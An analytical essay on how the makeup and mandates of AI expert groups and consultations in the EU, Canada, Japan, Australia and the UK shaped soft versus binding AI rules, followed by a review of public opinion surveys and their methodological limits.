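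In spring 2018 the European Commission sought members for a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. Its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* planned for up to 30, whom the head of its digital department, DG CNECT, would appoint. The Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018) announced 52 members, and VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* reported 500 applicants.

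Published counts of the members differ. The April 2019 article *No red lines* (Klöver and Fanta) gives 52, and *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (EUobserver, 2022) gives 56. Breton, the commissioner responsible for the internal market, gave 50 in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022).

| Count | Total | Business | Academia | Civil society | Public bodies |
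|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klöver and Fanta | 52 | 26 (50%), of whom 23 from companies | Not stated | 10, counting consumer and civil rights organisations | Not stated |
| EUobserver | 56 | 26 (46%) | 21 | 6 | 3 |
| Breton, for the final group | 50 | 23 (46%) | 17 | 6 | 4 |

The totals differ mainly because members joined and left. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, left in October 2018. The European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only when one of its member unions gave one up. Breton told the European Parliament that the Commission filled vacancies from a reserve list. The group had 52 members at the start and 50 at the end, and the figure of 56 probably includes everyone who ever sat on it. Business always held half of the seats or slightly fewer.

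EUobserver also found that at least nine of the academics and civil society members belonged to institutions that received funding from large technology companies. Counting them as business members would raise the business share to about 63 per cent, but such ties don't seem to predict well what a member argued for. Access Now, for example, is a digital rights group that takes some money from technology companies, yet it pushed for bans inside the expert group.

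According to EUobserver, internal documents show that the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies. Breton's explanation was that the group needed businesses of different types and sizes from different sectors. That may be true, but the same argument would justify including a wide range of unions, patient groups and consumer organisations.

### Guidelines without red lines

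The call for applications listed two main documents for the group to write, ethics guidelines and then policy recommendations, and stated that neither would bind the Commission to any follow-up. The guidelines would therefore have been soft law even if the Commission had appointed only campaigners, but the members could influence how strict the guidelines were.

The members disagreed most visibly about whether to name "red lines", uses of AI that should be off limits in Europe whatever their benefits. The group asked Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define them. After several workshops, the two proposed a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

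Metzinger told EUobserver that the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, then instructed him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. He said industry representatives had threatened to leave if the word stayed in. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DigitalEurope, had made sure that "red lines" was removed too. Neither term is in the final guidelines of April 2019, which refer instead to "concerns" and "tensions" between principles.

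The words undoubtedly disappeared, but the claim that industry removed them rests on the testimony of members who lost the argument. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment in 2019 and did not answer EUobserver in 2022. Metzinger's account is more credible because he gave it before the guidelines came out and has not changed it since. In slides for a European Parliament seminar in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) wrote that there were no non-negotiable red lines any more and called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". He also told Klöver and Fanta that the guidelines were the best document on the subject so far, which suggests he did not want only to discredit them.

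Academics, like the companies, threatened to withdraw. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of human control. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi said they would leave if it stayed, and the group cut it down to a footnote. When Google's representative proposed copying a passage from Google's own ethics guidelines, other members refused.

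The group's decision rule helps to explain these episodes. The group was supposed to reach consensus, but if that failed, a simple majority of members could adopt a text and dissenters could attach their reasons. A majority of the 52 members was 27, so the 26 business members could have blocked any text by voting together but could not have passed one alone. However, no source describes a vote, and even a few members could influence the text by threatening to walk out. Two academics were enough to shrink the section on long-term risks this way.

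The group's mandate probably gave the companies' threat more force than their seats did. Voluntary guidelines are only useful if companies adopt them, so a text that Google, SAP and Airbus had publicly abandoned would have been close to worthless, whereas a law does not need the consent of the firms it covers. If this is right, the Commission gave industry much of its leverage when it asked for voluntary guidelines, before it had appointed anyone.

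Most members agreed more than the quarrel suggests. In *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet*, Palladino collected what members had said or written about AI, where possible before they joined, and coded the statements of 40 of the 52. Business and civil society members shared most ideas, such as transparency and respect for fundamental rights, and split only on regulation. Business members warned against heavy-handed rules, while civil society members and some others wanted legislation specific to AI.

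Palladino also mapped which members had previously worked or studied at the same organisations. Twenty-nine formed one network, mostly academic and technical, seven company members formed another, and 16 had no such link to anyone in the group. Civil society organisations were most concentrated among those 16, so they started with fewer relationships than the academics or the companies, which a count of seats does not show. Because the Commission did not publish meeting transcripts, Palladino could not trace whether this mattered.

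### The same group with a different task

In June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, the group published its policy recommendations. Of the real cases, these two documents come closest to a controlled comparison. The group had nearly the same members and decision rule for both, but the guidelines set out principles for companies, while the recommendations advised governments.

Unlike the guidelines, the expert group's later recommendations included bans. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation founded by members of the group, summarises them in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The proposals it lists include a ban on the mass scoring of individuals with AI and an end to disproportionate mass surveillance. The group also recommended that governments define red lines, a term that had been dropped from the guidelines. Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific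 recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reports that the members favoured rules graded by risk and wanted the EU to map the laws that already applied.

The group proposed that governments discuss red lines with stakeholders. This postponed the decision, so industry had not given in. Pachl, who shared responsibility with Bonefeld-Dahl for drafting the recommendations, later called the part on regulation "rather watered-down". Access Now, whose policy manager sat on the group, complained in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the text fell short of what was needed to enforce human rights. Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations of the EU High-Level Expert Group*, criticised the recommendations for failing to acknowledge key issues of power and infrastructure in the digital economy, and faulted the range of expertise behind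 them.

The group's task changed between April and June, and Metzinger attacked the guidelines in the press during that time, which may have embarrassed some members into accepting stronger language. Still, the group recommended prohibitions with business holding nearly half its seats, so a business share of that size does not by itself keep a group from recommending them.

Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High Level Working Group on AI* describes the recommendations as a call for 33 actions addressed to policymakers. Like the guidelines, they did not bind the Commission, so both documents would be classed as soft law. But the guidelines contain voluntary principles, while the recommendations contain proposals for hard law.

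### From the group's advice to the AI Act

The Commission extended the group's mandate by a year, and the members used the extra year to produce a self-assessment checklist for companies and a paper on three sectors. Meanwhile, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's new president, announced that she wanted to regulate AI.

In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission said that existing law already covered most of the guidelines' requirements. It considered adding mandatory requirements for high-risk uses and a voluntary label for other uses. This was stricter than the guidelines, but it disappointed many members of the group. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, two of the group's ethicists wrote that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

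They had some reason to be disappointed. A draft leaked in January had suggested a five-year moratorium on facial recognition in public spaces, but the published version called only for a "broad European debate". According to MIT Technology Review, Michael Veale was not surprised by the change, because early Commission drafts are often bolder than the final text for tactical reasons. If so, the Commission may never have meant to keep the moratorium, and its removal need not be a sign of industry influence.

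The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to EUobserver, the proposal took up five of the group's seven requirements, which companies such as IBM, SAP and AXA had by then endorsed or cited in their own policies. The Commission left out environmental and social well-being as "too vague for a legal act". The group therefore had considerable influence on the content of the law, although it had written the requirements as voluntary principles.

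The Act that became law in 2024 also deals with most of the examples that Metzinger's working group had listed. It bans social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places and requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. It does not apply to military systems. The expert group cannot take credit for these provisions, since the European Parliament and many campaigners had asked for something similar. But the law is much stricter than the group's membership or guidelines would have suggested.

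### Codes that were voluntary from the start

Canada's 2023 consultation appears to have combined industry-heavy advice with a voluntary outcome. The innovation ministry, ISED, wanted a code of practice for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. ISED's *What We Heard* reports seven roundtables between 10 August and 15 September, as well as bilateral meetings and 24 written submissions. In total, 92 organisations and individuals gave feedback.

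The ministry published an unsorted list of participants. Excluding three unaffiliated Canadians, it has 84 entries, which divide roughly as follows.

| Type of participant | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, including banks and investment funds | 36 | 43% |
| Business associations | 7 | 8% |
| Law firms and consultancies | 7 | 8% |
| Academics and research institutes | 18 | 21% |
| Others, such as arts bodies, think tanks, AI non-profits and the privacy commissioner | 16 | 19% |

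Businesses and their associations make up 51 per cent of the list, or 60 per cent with the law firms and consultancies. Some entries could go in a different row, and the list does not separate people who attended a roundtable from those who only wrote in. Even so, business was about as prominent as in the EU's group.

The ministry had decided before the first roundtable that firms would adopt the code voluntarily, as a stopgap until Parliament passed a proposed AI law, so the participants could only discuss the details. They disagreed about whether the code should cover all generative AI or only the most capable systems, whether small firms could afford measures such as adversarial testing, and how much companies should disclose about their training data. Some doubted that a voluntary code would be of any use, but the government was not consulting them on whether to have one.

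The government published its code later that September. The participants may have influenced its title, since some had found "code of practice" confusing and the final version is a "code of conduct". Canada ended up with no binding rules, though the companies did not decide this. The proposed law died when the government prorogued Parliament in January 2025, leaving only the stopgap code.

Japan's economy ministry convened the Expert Group on How AI Principles Should Be Implemented, which concluded in 2021 that binding requirements for AI across all sectors were unnecessary for the time being and proposed non-binding guidelines instead. The government had already adopted the principles in 2019, so a group with this title was always likely to write guidance on following them. Unlike the Canadian participants, its members gave an explicit opinion on whether to have binding law. Japan's 2025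 AI law contains no penalties for companies, which is consistent with the group's advice but also with the government's long-standing preference.

Governments often choose soft law, so industry's presence in an expert group is not needed to explain that choice. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University compiled the database of 634 soft law programmes that Hadfield and Clark cite. In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Gutierrez said that government institutions had created more than 40 per cent of them. Governments took part in more programmes than industry or non-profits, which surprised both researchers. In Europe, governments led the vast majority, while in the United States, governments, companies and non-profits each accounted for somewhat more than 20 per cent.

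Marchant had seen the reasons about 15 years earlier, at a private meeting of US federal agencies on nanotechnology. Every agency expected to rely on soft law in the short term, because it would take about ten years to settle the definitions and measurement methods that regulations need. The database still can't rule out that lobbying played a part in some of the 634 programmes, because it does not record who advised the governments that set them up. Gutierrez also described two motives for soft law that a count of programmes does not distinguish. Governments issue it to warn companies that hard law is coming, and companies write it to keep hard law away, as the US video game industry did with its age ratings. Canada's code began as a government warning of this kind but may have ended up helping companies avoid hard law.

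### Groups that favoured binding rules

Australia followed the same pattern as Canada but with the opposite result. In January 2024 its government said it would consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. The next month it appointed a temporary group of 12 experts to advise on them. Most were academics, and none worked for a large technology company. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" on topics such as testing, human oversight and record-keeping.

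The group had hardly any industry members and advised on a proposal for binding law, as critics of industry-heavy groups would expect. But the government had raised the idea of mandatory rules before it picked the members, so it may have appointed people who were comfortable with them. In December 2025 the government dropped the proposed guardrails from its national AI plan and chose to rely mainly on existing laws. The expert group had finished its work by then, so its makeup cannot explain the reversal.

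Some panels have no government client and can speak freely. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Policy Delphi, in which researchers send experts several rounds of questionnaires to map their disagreements. The researchers contacted 203 experts on European AI policy in 2024, and 29 answered at least one of two rounds.

In the later round, the researchers asked whether the EU should keep relying on industry to regulate itself, with technical standards, conformity assessments and, for general-purpose AI, codes of practice. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), 35 per cent chose 1, 45 per cent chose 2, 10 per cent chose 3 and 10 per cent chose 4, for a mean of 1.95.

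Only one of the 19 experts in that round came from industry. Seven worked for NGOs or think tanks, six were academics and five were EU officials. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this mix may have produced greater faith in formal regulation. The effect could be large because the result is an average of the panel's answers. If half the panel had come from companies and their average answer had been 4, the overall mean would have been about 3, the neutral point.

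The experts preferred enforceable rules, but more than half also considered standard-setting with industry important for keeping EU rules up to date, so they probably rejected only industry policing itself. They thought voluntary measures were more likely than the rules they preferred. If a ministry had asked the same 19 people what was achievable within a year, they might well have written a voluntary code.

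A panel with few companies does not always favour regulation. Ojanen and colleagues mention an earlier Delphi study on AI ethics, by Stahl and colleagues, in which formal regulation was among the measures experts supported least. The different mix of experts is only one possible reason for the contrast, since that panel also faced a different list of options.

In spring 2026 the University of Edinburgh held a one-day "stakeholder assembly" for 99 people from government, the National Health Service (NHS), finance, academia, civic groups and the wider public. It resembled an invited expert group more than a citizens' assembly, although it included members of the public. The university's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that participants wanted the law to require that any private company's access to Scottish NHS data benefit the public. They also wanted the UK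 to set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI.

Here the organiser may matter more than the members. Oliver Escobar, who designed the event, is a professor of public policy and democratic innovation, a field that includes the study of citizens' assemblies. If a trade association had invited the same 99 people to discuss growth, they probably would not have made that recommendation. The demand on health data is harder to explain this way. It did not come from campaigners alone, but the university does not break the participants down by type, so it is unclear how many of them the demand would have affected.

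### A roundtable that split

A group that does not have to agree can record its disagreements. On 13 June 2023 the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, invited its members to an online discussion of the UK government's plans for AI. The government proposed five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own sectors, without a new AI regulator or a general AI law. ODI's *Principles and power* lists the kinds of organisation that took part, including regulators, large and small technology companies and civil society groups, but gives no numbers.

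The organisers asked participants to place their comments on a line from "fundamental problems" to "seems about right", and found a relatively even spread. Critics said that regulators would get no new powers and that companies would face confusing guidance. Supporters thought that healthcare and social media needed different rules. Most comments on whether the principles would cover the risks of AI were sceptical, and the ODI singled out only one as particularly positive.

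The comments are anonymous, so readers cannot check whether the supporters were companies. One participant warned that large companies sometimes ask for regulation to block smaller rivals, which suggests that business opinion was not uniform. If the ODI had needed a joint statement, it could have hidden the split by endorsing only the five principles, which had broad support. The government kept its principles non-statutory in its February 2024 response.

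### Members, mandate or the government's own choice

These cases cannot show whether membership or mandate decided the result, because no two of them have the same mandate and different members. Business held about half of the places in the EU's group and in Canada's consultation, which produced voluntary texts, and had a small role in Australia's group and the European Delphi, which leaned towards binding rules. That pattern fits an explanation based on membership, but it fits one based on mandate just as well. Where a government set the task, the output took the form the government had asked for, whether guidelines, a code or mandatory guardrails. The Delphi and the Edinburgh assembly had few industry voices or an organiser with a particular interest, but they also had no official who wanted a voluntary code.

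The EU's expert group is the only case in which nearly the same people worked under different mandates. They left red lines out of one document and called for them in another, which suggests that the mandate mattered more than the membership. Membership still seems to have affected how demanding the text was, within a form that the Commission had already chosen. If Metzinger and Pachl are right, companies took the firmest language out of the guidelines, and a group without companies would have kept it.

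It is harder to establish whether governments pick members to suit a decision they have already made. The order of events hints at this in Canada and Australia, where the type of rule was under consideration before anyone was invited, and in Japan, where the government's principles came before the group. Yet no published document shows officials choosing or rejecting someone because of their views on binding law. The EU's case counts against a simple version of this theory, because the Commission appointed many companies and then proposed a binding law that many of them wanted to weaken. The Commission's political leadership had changed in between, and the Australian government's priorities had also changed when it abandoned its guardrails. In both places, the outcome reflected the government of the day more than the advisers.

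| Case | Members | Task | How the group decided | Conclusion | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, guidelines (2019) | 52 at first; 46–50% business | Write ethics guidelines | Consensus, with majority vote as fallback | Voluntary principles, no red lines | Used five of seven requirements in its AI Act proposal |
| EU expert group, recommendations (2019) | Nearly the same | Advise on policy and investment | The same | Some bans; asked governments to define red lines | Proposed a binding law in 2021, with some bans |
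| Japan (2021) | Experts chosen by the economy ministry | Put existing AI principles into practice | Joint report | No general binding rules for now | Issued guidelines; passed a law without penalties in 2025 |
| Canada (2023) | 84 listed entries; 51–60% business | Comment on a voluntary code | None; officials summarised | Mixed views; some doubted a voluntary code | Published the code; the planned law lapsed |
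| UK, ODI roundtable (2023) | Regulators, companies, civil society; numbers unknown | React to the government's plan | None; comments on a scale | Evenly spread | Kept its principles non-statutory |
| Australia (2024) | 12, mostly academics | Advise on safeguards, including mandatory ones | Advice to the government | Fed into a proposal for ten mandatory guardrails | Proposed them in 2024, dropped them in 2025 |
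| European Policy Delphi (2024) | 19 in the later round; one from industry | Answer researchers' questions | Separate answers, averaged | 80% against continued self-regulation | Not a government exercise |
| Edinburgh assembly (2026) | 99 from public bodies, finance, academia and the public | Recommend action to two governments | One day of structured discussion | Legal duty on health data; permanent citizens' assembly | Too recent to judge |

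## Representative surveys and survey experiments

Expert groups and open consultations collect the views of people who were invited by officials or had a reason to write in. A representative survey can estimate what the wider public wants, but most polls on AI measure how people feel about the technology, and only a few measure what kind of rules they would choose.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey that asked directly about AI rules. In December 2025, the survey company Dynata put the questions to 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents first rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3, and country averages ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China. Almost any set of rules could satisfy people who agree with such a general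 statement, so the researchers followed it with an experiment.

### Choosing between two sets of rules

In a conjoint experiment, researchers describe each option as a bundle of features, vary the features at random and ask people to choose between the bundles. Lundgren and Tallberg showed respondents pairs of proposals like this one:

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
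| The actors developing it would be | government authorities | technology firms |
| It would regulate AI at the | national level | international level |

Respondents judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. For each pair, they picked the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 to 7. Before each topic, they read a few lines on the benefits and risks.

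Someone who picks Proposal 1 in the example may care about safety, trust the government or dislike international rules, and one answer is not enough to tell which. But a computer combined the features at random, so over thousands of choices, proposals aimed at safety came from governments about as often as from firms, and were national about as often as international. The difference in how often people chose safety and innovation proposals is therefore the effect of the aim alone.

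People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 per cent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 per cent, a gap of 12.5 points. Government authorship and international scope each raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by only 2.9 points.

These gaps look smaller than they would in a direct contest, because both proposals had the same aim in three out of seven pairs, and one of them had to win. Without those pairs, safety would have beaten innovation by about 61 to 39. Government beat firms by only about 52.5 to 47.5.

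The three effects are roughly additive, so they can be added to estimate how often any combination would win. National rules that firms write to protect people's safety would win about 53 per cent of comparisons, and international rules that governments write to promote innovation would win about 47 per cent. On average, respondents cared more about the purpose of the rules than about who wrote them.

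The results also differ widely between countries, which the averages don't show. The table gives each gap in percentage points, and a minus sign means people leaned towards firms or national rules.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
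| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Only respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States clearly preferred government to firms. Brazilians leaned slightly towards firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private rule-makers where the state is less well equipped to govern a complex technology. Trust may also play a part, because respondents generally trusted technology companies more than their government, especially in India and South Africa. The Chinese figure may overstate support for government, since people in an authoritarian state may hesitate to tell a pollster that they prefer companies.

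Preferences also varied by topic. Respondents favoured government over firms by 4.6 points on policing and 3.4 points on warfare. On the workplace the gap was 0.6 points, too small to count as a preference, and this was the only topic on which respondents in Brazil and South Africa leaned towards firms. A ministry that consults the public on AI in hiring might therefore find less support for state authority than one that asks about facial recognition.

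### Who writes the rules, and whether they bind

Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask whether the rules should be legally binding. The proposals named the actors "developing" a regulation, and the introduction described the alternatives as public regulation by government authorities and private self-regulation by technology firms. They told respondents nothing about fines, inspections or courts.

Who writes a rule does not determine whether it is binding, as the voluntary US risk management framework and the European AI standards show. A respondent who chose "technology firms" might have wanted experts to draft rules for a regulator to enforce, and one who chose "government authorities" might have been happy with non-binding official guidance.

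The preference for government over firms also depended on the order of the topics. The researchers showed the three topics in random order, and government's lead was 4.0 points larger in the second topic people saw than in the first, and 2.9 points larger in the third. Since the overall lead was 2.9 points, it must have been only about half a point in the first topic. People seem to have started with almost no preference and formed one as they answered, either by thinking about it or out of habit. The preference for safety did not change significantly with the order.

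Respondents also chose the proposal listed first 55.8 per cent of the time, an advantage of 11.6 percentage points over the second and almost as large as the effect of aiming at safety. This does not distort the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions, but it suggests that many choices were close to guesses.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that US policy, which emphasises innovation, self-regulation and national flexibility, is the furthest from what citizens want, including American citizens. The evidence is strong on innovation but weaker on self-regulation and national flexibility. American respondents preferred government to firms as the regulator by under three points, and had no clear preference between national and international rules.

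### Social class and the preference for government

Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of the three. The elite respondents' preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger, and they put 8.5 points less weight on safety. Members of expert groups also tend to be well paid and well educated, but the first result suggests that such people are not generally more comfortable with self-regulation, which could otherwise have explained why expert groups recommend voluntary codes.

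The first difference suggests that class alone does not explain soft law. A group of affluent professionals with no connection to industry would, if anything, want more public authority than a cross-section of the population, though it might put less emphasis on using that authority to prevent harm. Respondents who correctly answered three factual questions about AI also leaned further towards government, so knowing more about AI does not seem to push people towards self-regulation either.

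However, the researchers had not planned the class comparison in advance, and it pools seven different countries. Almost half of the Indian sample and 35 per cent of the Chinese sample counted as high-income, compared with about 13 per cent in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The elite group therefore probably contains many Chinese and Indian respondents. Chinese respondents of all classes had the weakest preference for safety and the strongest for government, the same pattern as the elite's. Some of the gap between classes may be a gap between countries, and the researchers do not report the gap within each country.

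### Experts and the public on the same questions

An expert's employer may matter more than class. In 2024 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan US polling organisation, put the same questions to 5,410 members of the public and 1,013 experts (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). The public sample was adults from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling addresses. The experts were people living in the United States who had written for or presented at at least one of 21 AI conferences.

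| View | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | About 60% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
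| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

The experts were about four times as likely as the public to be more excited than concerned about AI, but almost as likely to worry about too little regulation. Similarly, in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, Chinese respondents were the most likely to see AI as an opportunity and also agreed most strongly that it requires regulation. A poll on whether people like AI is therefore a poor guide to the rules they want.

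The chapter on rules, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), reports that 60 per cent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private firms. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate. If a ministry replaced two academics on a ten-person panel with two company employees, the expected number of members who distrust companies would fall by about 0.4, so most such panels would look much the same. But Pew's respondents answered privately as individuals, unlike a company's delegate to an expert group.

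The experts were just as divided by gender on another question, with 53 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women more excited than concerned. Counting only industry seats would miss this difference.

The expert figures describe only the people who answered. Nobody has a census of AI experts, so Pew could not weight its sample to match one. It also had too few respondents from government or non-profits to report them separately. Conference authors are mostly researchers, and the lawyers, lobbyists and policy staff who fill many expert groups might answer differently.

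### Support for regulation when it seems to cost nothing

More recent US polls suggest that the public still wants regulation. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 65 per cent of Americans surveyed in summer 2026, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

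The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults in late September. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76 per cent said "too fast", compared with 54 per cent of Republicans.

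The pollsters also asked how important various goals should be to the government. About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many gave that rating to protecting workers. Around half gave it to promoting innovation and slightly fewer to competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

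Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them very important. A government has to choose between goals when a safety test delays a product or a rule that protects some jobs harms others. Ratings like these show that people want human control but don't show what they would give up for it.

Some pollsters do include a drawback in their questions. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), an opinion article, cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so for them a slowdown is a benefit. A harder test would mention a drawback that respondents would feel themselves, such as higher prices or a longer wait for a medical treatment.

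In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, respondents have to choose between safety and innovation, and they still favor safety. But "innovation" is abstract here, and they lose nothing themselves by giving it up.

People can also support regulation without expecting it to work. As the table of Pew's results shows, most Americans lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither major party to do a good job on AI. An official could read the demand for more regulation as support for a new law or for a body independent of politicians, and these polls do not show which reading is right.

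### How the wording changes the result

Two US polls in spring 2026 asked whether AI does more harm or more good, and got very different answers. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34 per cent expected more good. In May, Gallup and Bentley University found that nearly four in ten thought it did more harm and only 9 per cent thought it did more good, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

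The results probably differ mainly because Gallup offered a middle answer and Quinnipiac did not. About half of Gallup's respondents chose neither side, and many of them would presumably have picked one if forced to. The comparison isn't perfect, because Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives and interviewed them by telephone, while Gallup used a web survey. Even so, a company could quote one poll to show that a third of Americans see AI as a net good, and a campaign group could quote the other to show that fewer than one in ten do.

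The Pew Research Center's own polls also ask different questions. In February 2026, Pew asked what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In June, it asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more excited or more concerned (exact wording in Pew Research Center, 2026).

| Poll | Negative | Positive | Middle answer | Negative answers for each positive one |
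|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March: harm or good | 55% | 34% | Not offered | 1.6 |
| Semafor on Gallup, May: harm or good | Nearly 40% | 9% | About half | About 4 |
| Pew Research Center, February: effect on society | 40% | 16% | 31% | 2.5 |
| Pew Research Center, June: excited or concerned | 52% | 9% | 37% | 5.8 |

In all four, negative answers outnumber positive ones, but the ratio ranges from under two to almost six. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reaches the same conclusion from five US surveys. Polls on AI therefore show more reliably which way opinion leans than how far, and a single percentage is weak evidence of how strict the public wants the law to be.

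Repeating the same question gives more reliable evidence of change. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. The 2021 question was worded differently, asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" after a short definition. The later, shorter wording might explain some of the rise, but the share was still 38 per cent at the end of 2022, so most of the rise probably reflects the arrival of ChatGPT and the debate that followed.

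None of these polls is representative of the whole world. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup surveyed 37 countries and found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them.

### What respondents know

*What does the public think about AI?*, a review of opinion research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that familiarity with AI is growing but remains uneven. In a three-question quiz by Lundgren and Tallberg, only 23 per cent of respondents got every answer right. In one question, they had to pick the AI application from four options, including a USB drive, an electric pencil sharpener and face recognition on a phone. In another, they had to pick the AI company from a list that included Maersk and Allianz.

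People who know little about a subject can still have firm and reasonable views on what the state should protect them from, but they are less likely to have views on which policy instruments it should use. A respondent who has never heard of conformity assessments cannot say whether companies should be allowed to carry out their own, although much of the dispute over the EU's AI Act is about such details.

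Many respondents also say they are unsure. In Pew's 2024 survey, a third of the public did not know whether AI would harm or benefit them personally, compared with 9 per cent of the experts. But more experts than members of the public were uncertain whether the government would regulate too much or too little (21 per cent compared with 16 per cent), so knowing more about AI does not seem to make the question of regulation easier.

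Researchers can also let people propose measures in their own words. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues gave Americans short stories about harm from AI in the news media, such as the spread of misinformation. Each participant suggested twelve measures and named who should carry them out. A second group rated how much they agreed with the proposals and judged which should come first.

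This method can bring up ideas that a questionnaire writer would not think of, and it lets researchers ask directly who should act. But the researchers still shaped the list. An expert on the team swapped three of the ten harms for others that seemed easier to address through policy. The team then merged similar proposals, replaced specific names such as "Congress" with "Government", and removed suggestions that were not policy, such as families stepping in to help a relative, which left 228 measures. The stories described only harms, so participants had little reason to suggest leaving the technology alone.

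### Who answers, and who pays

Roser included only surveys that sampled people at random, either by calling randomly generated telephone numbers or by using panels recruited at random. Opt-in panels, which anyone can join, can give badly wrong results. In one opt-in poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its own panel the same question, 3 per cent agreed.

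Lundgren and Tallberg's survey would not have met this standard. Dynata recruits its panels through online channels and partner networks, and for this survey it filled quotas for age, gender and education. Random assignment of proposals makes the comparisons sound for the people who answered, but it does not ensure that those people resemble their country's population. This matters most in countries where many people are offline.

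In the Indian sample, only 5 per cent of respondents had a low level of education, so the weights had to make up for the people who were missing. The highest weight was 17.4 and the lowest 0.28, so one person could count as much as 62 others. Indians' preference for government over firms was statistically significant only without the weights. The finding that Indians have no preference may therefore depend on how a few people answered.

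Some respondents in online panels click through without reading. Lundgren and Tallberg included a question about news sources, with text telling people to ignore the question and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". About 61 per cent of all respondents followed the instruction, and 47 per cent did in India. The preferences were slightly stronger among those who followed it, so careless answers probably made the differences look smaller than they are.

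The sponsor of a poll also chooses the questions. A trade association might ask whether the government should "let our companies compete with China", while a campaign group might ask whether it should "protect children from dangerous AI". Both could win large majorities from the same sample, and each could truthfully call its result representative. Reading the full wording is the best protection against this, and Roser included only polls whose sponsors publish it.

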